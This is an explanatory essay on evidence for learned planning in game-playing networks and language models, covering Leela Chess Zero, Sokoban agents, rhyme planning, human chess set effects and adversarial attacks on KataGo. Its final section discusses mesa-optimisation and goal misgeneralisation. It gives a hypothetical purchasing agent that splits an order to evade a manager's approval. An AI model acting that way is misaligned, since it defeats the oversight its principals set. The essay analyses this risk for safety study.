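Later work has mostly extended the training side of the result. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar relationship between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. For chess, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* gives a hint of how far search can make up for weaker recognition. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the main one, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the main network reached about 3,114 with 10,000. The smaller network was still weaker with ten times as many searches, although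 each of its searches took less computation.

The exchange may be easier in Hex on a 9-by-9 board, where Jones's best agents matched perfect play. In either game, two agents can be equally strong even if one depends heavily on search and the other hardly at all. This difference shows up when each agent is tested with several different amounts of search, but not in a single rating.

### Extra steps in Sokoban

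Guez and colleagues, who define planning by behaviour, tested whether a network with no built-in search can use extra time. Their network played Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues trained a three-layer network from reward alone. It ran its layers three times at every step, carried its internal state from one step to the next, and solved 99% of ordinary levels. When they made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory wasn't laid out like the board, did not improve.

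The choice of levels probably made this effect easier to find. The medium levels were ones that a smaller agent had failed ten times, and that agent lost its memory after every step. Carrying computation forward was therefore likely to help on these levels.

Guez and colleagues also compared three layers run three times with nine different layers run once. The nine-layer agent learned more slowly but eventually solved 94% of medium levels, against 91.5% for the three-layer agent, so a longer stack of layers could replace the repeated ones. An explicit search guided by a small network still solved more of the hardest levels. It solved 94% in 10 hours, while the nine-layer agent solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

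A follow-up, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that the benefit of eight extra steps of computation appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. The agent may have come to recognise what to do on medium levels, as AlphaZero's network does with positions it once had to search. It may also have learned to plan faster, or had fewer failures left for the extra steps to fix. Using probes, Bush and colleagues found that the agent's internal plan becomes more accurate during the extra steps, which is evidence that they do more than help it read the board.

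*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared Sokoban agents that carry their internal state between steps with agents that don't, giving both about the same computation per step. With the smallest compute budget, the best agent that carried its state had four layers, while the best one that didn't had eight and did much worse. With the largest budget, agents without carried state were still improving with depth at 16 layers.

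Anokhin and colleagues also used probes to compare two agents that carried their state from step to step. The two-layer agent's plan was less complete at first than the four-layer agent's, but it caught up within a few steps, and the two agents performed almost equally well. Cutting the computation in each step may therefore not visibly harm performance, because the agent can finish its plan after it starts moving.

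Carried state lets an agent stick to a plan it has already made, so its benefit may not come entirely from extra computation.

### What would separate planning from refinement?

Extra computation steps could help a Sokoban agent even if it doesn't plan. Its layers work mainly on neighbouring squares, so it may need several steps to relate one side of the board to the other, although Guez and colleagues added a shortcut to speed this up. Its internal state may also need a few steps to settle at the start of a level. Three controls would help separate these explanations.

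| Control | If the agent is planning | If it is reading the board better | If its state is settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use levels with longer solutions but similar walls and boxes | The benefit of waiting grows | The benefit stays about the same | The benefit stays about the same |
| Let it wait, then move the targets just before it acts | It loses most of the benefit | It keeps most of the benefit | It keeps the benefit |
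| Let it wait in front of a different level | It gains nothing | It gains nothing | It keeps the benefit |

Moving the targets is the most useful of these because it changes only the goal. The researcher should look at the first pushes that can't be undone, since an agent that replans while moving might recover before the test ends.

An agent could also start with a rough guess at its next move and keep correcting it. This may still be planning, since a plan can take shape through repeated correction. It depends on whether the agent is refining a representation of later moves or only its preference for the next one. The controls in the table can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the agent's choice changes.

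If extra time makes no difference, the agent may still be planning. It may have already finished its plan, or its design may not let it use the extra time. Ruoss and colleagues' network does the same amount of computation for every move it scores, so any look-ahead has to fit within its 16 layers. To test for look-ahead, researchers could train networks of different depths and compare them on puzzles grouped by solution length. If the networks look ahead layer by layer, longer solutions should need more layers. The long and short puzzles would have to contain equally common patterns, or the shallow networks might fail on the long ones because they had seen fewer like them.

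## Can look-ahead be found inside a neural network?

Researchers can record a neural network's internal activity while it chooses a move, change part of that activity and run the same choice again, which psychologists could not do with chess masters. With these methods, researchers have found look-ahead in a chess network and something close to a complete planning process in a network that plays Sokoban. The evidence from language models is more mixed.

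### Three methods on one chess position

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its search program. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. At every layer it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine the information stored for a particular square. Components called attention heads pass information between squares.

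In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should hold information about the rook move while it is still choosing the knight move. There are three ways to check this.

- **Probing.** Researchers train a probe on many puzzles to predict the square of the follow-up move. If it picks out h4 here, the network's activity contains that information.
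- **Activation patching.** Researchers make a small change to the position, in this case on h6, so that the knight move no longer works. They run the network on the changed position, copy its activity for h4 at one layer, and paste it into a run on the original position. If the network becomes less confident in the knight move, its choice depended on what it held about h4.
- **Ablation.** Researchers set part of the activity to zero, such as the connection through which g6 receives information from h4, and see whether the choice changes.

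### Future moves inside Leela

A strong network can solve many puzzles without looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues first removed the easy ones. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they discarded any in which a far smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave one of the player's winning moves a probability above 10%. They then kept only those in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

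The researchers also used the small network to choose the changed positions. A change had to make Leela rate the original best move much lower while hardly affecting the small network's output. This made patching more likely to detect information that Leela uses and a weaker network does not.

Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. At layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of 61 other squares averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

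The important square also shifted from layer to layer. In the early layers it was the square where the researchers had changed the board, then the landing square of the follow-up move, and finally the landing square of the first move. Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, seems to carry information from the follow-up square to the first-move square. Cutting that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

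Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. If the follow-up is a rook move, the rook heads could help work out what the rook would attack from its new square. To test this, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing information out of that square. They used puzzles with lines longer than three plies, and in 60% of them the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, made little difference.

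Finally, a probe given the first move predicted where the follow-up move would land with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached 15%. The first probe was therefore reading information that came from Leela's training, not solving the puzzles by itself.

### Look-ahead or learned association?

The untrained network is a good control for what the probe can do alone, but it doesn't show how the trained network came to represent the follow-up move. A chess master who has seen the same knight sacrifice many times may think of the rook move immediately, because they remember the whole combination as one pattern. Leela's network learned from the results of an earlier version's searches, so it had many chances to learn such combinations. It might represent h4 because h4 belongs to a familiar pattern, and its preference for the knight move might depend on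 h4 for the same reason. Patching would then give much the same result as in a network that had examined the position after the rook move.

The experiment with the piece heads is stronger evidence of look-ahead. It left the link between the follow-up move's two squares intact and removed only information about what the piece could do after arriving. Considering what a piece could do from its new square is part of evaluating a future position. The experiment isn't conclusive, because Jenner and colleagues think these heads probably have simpler functions too.

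There is less evidence that Leela looks ahead to the opponent's reply. Patching the square of the reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply was usually obvious in their puzzles, or that missing the best defence doesn't lower the network's assessment of an attack. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither shows whether the network compares possible replies, as minimax does.

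The results also don't establish how often Leela looks ahead. Only 2.5% of the original puzzles passed the filtering, and puzzles are already more tactical than ordinary positions. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17%, and the connection from the follow-up square was no longer the most important part of L12H12 there. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also left out puzzles that Leela answered wrongly, so their results don't cover cases where a network finds the winning line internally but plays something else.

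### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network on longer puzzles and reported that it considers up to the seventh move of a line. Cruz counts in plies, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the square of the fifth move affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network.

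The effect also depended on the pattern of captures. The fifth move's square mattered a great deal if the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's third move, but hardly at all if the fifth move was a recapture on the square where the opponent had just moved. The same rule held for the third move, one turn earlier. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela has general mechanisms that work at several distances. The result is also evidence against the idea that Leela has memorised each combination separately.

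Leela seems to have a collection of specialised methods for looking ahead, each of which works in certain kinds of position. The head L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't. A general search procedure would treat all these lines alike. Shannon's program, for example, follows a line in the same way whether or not a piece has just been captured.

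Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. Cruz searched more than 4 million puzzles and found 609 with two promising first moves, each with a probability of at least 30% and a clear continuation. Patching a square that mattered later in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

This could mean that the network compares the two outcomes, but the probabilities of all the moves have to add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one candidate automatically helps the other. The experiment is good evidence that Leela holds information about two lines at once and that each line supports its own first move, but weaker evidence that it compares them before producing its output. Cruz acknowledges that the study can't settle whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

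### Plans that form and change in Sokoban

The Sokoban evidence is stronger because researchers have watched plans develop and have changed them. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". When drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. Each probe saw the activity for only one square and had only 160 parameters, so it could not have worked out a route by itself.

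The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once. In one level, the agent first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it reassigned a box to a different target. These selected examples show that the agent can revise its plans, but not how often it does. The improvement in its plans during extra thinking steps is more systematic evidence.

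To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. The table shows how often the agent completed the level by the long route after this change, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar strength instead.

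| Layer altered | Agent's own route | Same, random patterns | Route of a box | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to fill in the rest. In the examples they examined, its decoded plan changed to match the long route. The agent therefore seems to have made a new plan and followed it, rather than just being pushed into a different next step.

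Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network makes its plans. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a map of the board, and the researchers identified 59 that together hold the plan. In a typical one, a high value on a square means a box there will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

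The network builds a plan in roughly four steps:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. It extends these marks across the board, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and turns mainly when it can't continue straight on.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. If a box has two possible routes, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

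Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step on a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, and within two steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. Using their account of the network, they also made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40 level although it had trained on 10-by-10 boards.

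The second step works as a partial model of how boxes move, although nobody gave the network one. The network evaluates routes more crudely. Training penalised every extra step, but the values in the plan channels don't encode a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route because that one connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

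They found the main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately, so the result isn't specific to one training run. It may still depend on the network's design, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. That probably makes routes easier for the network to learn and certainly makes them easier for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network of another type and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

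### Planning ahead to a rhyme

A language model writing a rhyming couplet has a small planning problem, because the second line has to lead up to a suitable rhyme. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, an experiment by Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as the end, as we would expect if the model was writing towards a planned word.

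*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researchers also injected a new word into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Maar and colleagues looked for the same ability in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in a model's activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference at the end of the first line. Most models then used the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. Gemma2 9B, for example, wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight". The researchers also removed the first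 line and the last word of the second, then had the models fill in the missing word. The models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had to some extent set up the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models, which seems too strong. In most of the models, the change had a pronounced effect only when the researchers made it at the last word of the first line. A model that looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme would respond in the same way, because the change in effect altered the word's sound. Such a model could write the next line without preparing for the rhyme until the last few words.

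*Where's the Plan?* separates these possibilities by testing the line break. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme there. But patching the line break changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where up to 63% of the new lines switched rhyme. Five attention heads accounted for most of that effect. In the others, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, patching there had almost no effect, and the models still relied on the rhyme word. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that all three had a plan at the line break.

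Hanna and Ameisen found little long-range planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering could change the rhyme in the larger models, but the words leading up to it did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. Some features prepared for a word within a short phrase, such as "in the night". This fits the results of Maar and colleagues if most of these models plan a few words ahead rather than a whole line.

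In September 2026, Jacopin tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. When Jacopin injected a word at the line break, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but left the rhyme unchanged. An intervention can therefore strongly affect the output without changing a plan. Jacopin sees the findings as limiting where the Haiku result applies, not as refuting it.

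All these models are smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026. In all three families, the rhyme information at the line break became easier to read as models grew, so larger models may well plan further ahead.

### How the studies fare against the four criteria

| Study | Represents future states | Evaluates them against a goal | Choice depends on the evaluation | Adjusts to a new goal or new rules |
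|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues, Leela | Yes, in selected puzzles | Some evidence, from the piece heads | It depends on the follow-up move, less clearly on its evaluation | Not tested |
| Cruz, Leela | Yes, but only faintly by the seventh move | Unclear | Each of two lines supports its own first move | Not tested |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Yes | Examples of the agent dropping or improving plans | Altered plans change the route taken | New layouts only |
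| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Yes | Yes, by erasing blocked routes and choosing between open ones | Yes | Not tested |
| Rhyme studies, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B | Yes, a future word or rhyme | Little evidence | The rhyme depends on the represented word or sound | Not tested |

The Sokoban networks come closest to meeting all four. Bush and colleagues gave their agent levels with extra boxes and levels where walls appeared or disappeared, and it still formed plans. But the task was always to push boxes onto targets under the usual rules. Neither this agent nor Leela's policy network has an input for a different goal. Language models have such an input, but the internal evidence that they plan is much weaker.

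## What happens when a familiar pattern and a calculated answer conflict?

In most chess positions, recognition and calculation lead to the same move, so the move is little evidence of how the player chose it. Positions where they lead to different moves are more informative. There, strong players often settle for the familiar move, and Leela's policy network sometimes outputs a cautious move after its earlier layers favoured a winning one. Neither failure shows an inability to plan, since even Go programs that search thousands of positions per move lose to opponents who lead them into formations they misjudge.

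A conflict test needs two versions of each position. The first contains a familiar good move and a better move that is harder to see. The second is changed slightly so that the familiar move no longer works but the better one still does. Without the second version, a researcher can't tell whether a player who missed the better move in the first could have found it.

| Choice when both moves work | Choice when only the better move works | Likely explanation |
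|---|---|---|
| Familiar move | Better move | The familiar move got in the way |
| Familiar move | Some other move | The better move is too hard for the player |
| Better move | Better move | The player calculated it or knows a pattern for it |

Success is harder to interpret than failure, because a strong player may recognise the better move too.

### A well-known checkmate that hides a shorter one

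A familiar solution can keep people from seeing a better one, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect, after the German word for a mental set. Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. After five puzzles with the same long solution, more than 80% of people kept using it on puzzles that also had a shortcut. Then 64% failed a puzzle that only the shortcut could solve, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the long method.

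Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) measured the effect in chess in *Inflexibility of Experts*. In their first position, White could win in five moves by smothered mate, a famous combination. White gives up the queen next to the black king, a black rook has to capture it and so blocks the king's escape, and a knight gives checkmate. White could also checkmate in three moves. In the control version, a black bishop stood on h5 instead of c6 and guarded the square the knight needed, so only the three-move win remained.

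The researchers asked 34 strong players to think aloud as they looked for the shortest win in the first version, with no time limit. Those who missed it then saw the control version. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only the control version.

| Level | Average Elo | Found the short win with the smothered mate available | Found it in the control version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | Not tested |
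| International masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | Not tested | 0% |

With the smothered mate available, masters did about as well as class B players did without it. Bilalić and colleagues estimated the loss at about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 Elo points. That estimate is rough because the groups were small, with only six international masters. The loss for candidate masters could also be larger, because they scored 0% and couldn't score any lower.

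Other strong players did not expect this. Twelve of them saw both solutions and predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the short win. One said, "You'll have to find a harder problem than this."

All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Candidate masters gave up after a median of 8 seconds, although they needed 120 seconds on average to find the short win in the control version. Masters who missed the short win also gave up after a median of 8 seconds, but needed 44 on average in the control version. Bilalić and colleagues reject lack of effort as an explanation, because the players who succeeded had not looked for longer. That doesn't explain well why the others stopped so soon. Some of them might have found the win in another minute, so part of the effect may be that players stop searching early once they have a good solution.

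In a second experiment, players had five minutes to find the best move in more ordinary positions. The loss was about the same size. On the four harder problems, masters found the best move 69% of the time when the familiar move was available, about as often as class B players did when it wasn't (66%).

The players' spoken thoughts also showed that the better move came to mind first in half of the cases for grandmasters and international masters, but in only 9% for candidate masters. Bilalić and colleagues think the best players know the rarer patterns well enough to recall them quickly, and that any search was short and mostly checked remembered moves. The experiments may therefore test competition between strong and weak patterns as much as competition between patterns and calculation.

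Calculation probably mattered more in the third experiment, which tested 12 specialists in one opening. They knew that a certain pawn push works in the standard position but fails if White's bishop is on a different square. The test position had the bishop on that square, but a white knight had also moved, which made the push good again. Four of the five grandmasters found that it worked, and none of the other seven players did. Most players mentioned the push but rejected it. The best players examined it further and saw that the usual objection no longer applied.

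### What players look at

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the eye movements of candidate masters as they studied the smothered mate position or its control. Players who had found the smothered mate said they were looking for a better solution, but they kept looking back at the squares that mattered for that mate, and none of them found the shorter win. Players who saw the control version divided their attention evenly at first, then concentrated on the right squares shortly before they announced the answer.

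A later review, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, explains that the first idea directs a player's attention towards whatever supports it, without the player noticing. This influence also seems to persist after the idea is gone. Players who had first seen the version with both wins took 78 seconds to solve the control, compared with 37 seconds for players who started with the control.

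In think-aloud protocols, a player's statement that they are looking for alternatives is much weaker evidence of search than a line of moves they describe.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, asked what happens when the familiar move is bad. They gave four problems to 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In each problem, one corner of the board resembled a well-known checkmate, but the checkmate didn't work there and the best move was elsewhere. Experts looked at that corner within 0.4 seconds on average and club players within 0.7, which leaves little time for anything but recognition.

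In one problem the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In the other three problems it was a blunder, and no expert chose it and most club players avoided it. Both groups gradually looked away from the corner in those problems. Players seem to reject a familiar move more easily when it is a blunder than when it is only second best.

Only one problem was of the second-best kind, so the difference could come from that particular position. One problem in *Inflexibility of Experts* also gave the opposite result. Its familiar move led to a forced loss, yet only 13% of candidate masters found the right move. Perhaps players avoid a bad familiar move only if they can easily see why it is bad.

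Sheridan and Reingold add that looking time can mislead. Experts who chose the best move in the first problem still often glanced back at the corner, and some said they were considering how their move would affect the pieces there.

### Winning moves that Leela drops

A network can also miss a move that it had already found. In their layer-by-layer study of Leela's policy network, Sandmann and colleagues identified 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. They used Jenner and colleagues' filters for puzzles likely to need look-ahead, and also required that the network find the player's later moves once the first had been made.

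The winning move usually begins a sharp attack, and in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the player gives up material at some point in the line. In 68.3% of them, the network chose a quiet move instead. Yet Leela's value network rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the chosen move in 97.0% of the puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles. The landing square of the player's next move again had an unusually large effect on the first move. A probe identified that next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Look-ahead therefore seems to work much as usual here.

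It is less certain that look-ahead produced all of the forgotten solutions. Early layers tend to favour captures and middle layers checks, and more than three quarters of the winning moves are checks, so a layer could pick some of them by chance. One test suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation. Sandmann and colleagues took the puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the winning move first. Cutting the single connection that carries information back from the follow-up move displaced the winning move in 29.9% of them. In the rest, the information may travel by other routes, or the solutions may not need it.

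### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the final choice to "safety priors", by which they mean a learned preference for cautious chess, such as sheltering one's king and dealing with the opponent's threats. The term is unrelated to AI safety.

They measured this preference with parts of an old Stockfish evaluation function. For a feature c, such as the safety of the player's own king, the preference of a layer is

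Δc = Σₘ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(now)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. As an invented example, suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a preference of −25. If a later layer gives them 0.2 and 0.8, its preference is 0, so it leans more towards caution. In Leela, the late layers shifted in this direction on positions from ordinary games.

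To test whether the shift causes the dropped moves, the researchers identified a change in the network's activity that would reduce the weight it gives to the opponent's threats. Applying that change at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before. Random changes of the same kind helped far less.

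This is good evidence that cautious habits contribute, but steering did more than recover answers the network had already found. In the general set, it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Sacrifices and checks often win in puzzles, so a push towards aggressive moves will help whether or not the network has already found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues examined this objection and found that features singling out checks, captures or sacrifices tended to steer somewhat better. Three of their four main features still worked better than this tendency would predict.

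When they steered at layer 2 instead, about three quarters of the gain for the winning move appeared only in the final layer. This supports their explanation, because the early change seems to have worked mainly by weakening the later layers' preference for caution, and less by helping the earlier layers find the move.

### Would training or search choose the dropped move?

Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search, so training could have taught it the cautious moves. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on each forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, so training would have rewarded that move if the position had come up, though it probably never did. The final layer does help in puzzles the network solves, where it raises the median probability of the winning move from 47% to 80%. The network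 appears to apply a habit that works in most positions to rare ones where it is wrong.

The researchers also ran the full engine with search. The table shows how often it played the winning move in the forgotten puzzles when it used the policy from either the final layer or the layer before it.

| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
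| Layer before last | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

A short search corrects most of the mistakes because the value network already rates the right positions highly. The policy network assigns low probabilities to the moves that lead to those positions, but this only makes the search take longer to reach them.

### When search repeats the mistake

Search helps much less when the evaluation is wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, a Go program that searches much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any human. The researchers trained an attacker program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

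In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker led KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker was weak enough to lose to human amateurs.

| KataGo's visits per move | No search | 4,096 | 1 million | 10 million |
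|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games the attacker won | 100% | 97.3% | 82% | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. To see why so much search helps so little, suppose the value network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in every position where the ring is still on the board. The average is then 99% whether the search covers ten such positions or ten million. The search can find the danger only by following a line of play until the ring is captured.

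KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried stronger defences:

- They attacked a KataGo network from May 2024, which had trained on many more ring positions. A new attacker won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits.
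- They alternated between training KataGo and training attackers for nine rounds. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games at 512 visits.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. Ring attacks beat that too.

The successful attacks looked to people like slight variations on the first. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general danger. Networks released since May 2024 may be harder to beat.

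KataGo represents future positions, evaluates them and uses those evaluations to choose a move, so it is clearly planning when it loses these games. A wrong move in a conflict test is therefore weak evidence against planning. Giving the program more search can help locate the fault. If a little more search corrects the move, as in Leela, the program was probably proposing the wrong moves. If the mistake persists after a lot of search, the program's evaluation is the more likely cause.

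### How far does the comparison with people go?

Leela and the chess players both had an ability that did not show in the moves they chose. It appeared in the players when researchers moved the black bishop, and in Leela when researchers weakened its bias toward cautious moves.

The players in the smothered mate experiment apparently never found the shorter win, because the familiar idea came first and held their attention. Leela's network, by contrast, often had the winning move until the last layer, where it ranked another move higher. The opening specialists resemble Leela's network more closely, since most of them mentioned the right move before rejecting it. But they could have calculated for longer, whereas the policy network has a fixed number of layers and needs a separate search program to continue.

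KataGo is less like the players because its network usually had no correct judgement of the ring that a distraction could hide. People also learn how the attack works faster. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach novices to defend against it.

Language models may do something similar to Leela's late change of move. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which researchers could read a correct answer in a model's middle layers, but the final output reflected false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user. Researchers don't yet know whether this also happens to answers that a model has worked out over several steps, as in mathematics.

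## Why does it matter for safety whether an AI plans?

A system that plans can find ways to reach its goal that never came up in training. This makes it useful if it has the intended goal, but it also means that a system with the wrong goal can pursue it skilfully in new situations. Its past good behaviour is then a weaker guide to what it will do next. This is a good reason to find out whether an AI plans, though we would still need to find out what it is planning for, and a system that doesn't plan can still do serious harm.

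### From learned planning to loss of control

The argument that planning makes AI dangerous has four premises:

1. Training can produce a system that plans even if nobody designed it to.
2. The goal of such a system can differ from the one its developers had in mind.
3. A planner stays competent in new situations, so it can pursue the wrong goal effectively there.
4. Money, access and control over people help with a wide range of goals, so a capable planner may seek them.

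Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the safety concern about learned planning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. They call a network that has learned to run its own search a mesa-optimiser. Its programmers don't specify its objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training.

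They expect training to produce such networks when situations vary a lot. In their simple model, training has a total amount of optimisation P to spend, and the system will face N situations that each need a different policy. The trained system can do an amount x of optimisation itself in each situation, but producing a system that can do this uses up f(x) of the total. Training spreads the rest over all the situations, so each one benefits from

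(P − f(x)) / N + x

As an invented example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x².

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are two situations and nearly doubles the total when there are 60. The weakness of this comparison is its assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. Chess positions share many patterns, so a network without a search program can play well in positions it has never seen. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained from reward to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The evidence from Leela only partly supports this, since its policy network seems to look ahead with a collection of specialised methods, but the Sokoban networks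 fit the prediction better.

To show how an agent can learn the wrong goal, Hubinger and colleagues imagine one trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training, so the two goals lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed has a similar problem on a small scale. It doesn't always plan the shortest route, even though training penalised extra steps.

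A planner's competence carries over to new situations because it works out its actions from its goal. Suppose a company has an AI agent order supplies, and orders above $10,000 need a manager's approval. In testing, the manager replies promptly, and the agent always asks, whether it is following a learned routine or planning to get the supplies as soon as possible. If the manager then goes on holiday, an agent following the routine will probably keep asking, but a planner may split a $12,000 order into two orders of $6,000 to avoid needing approval.

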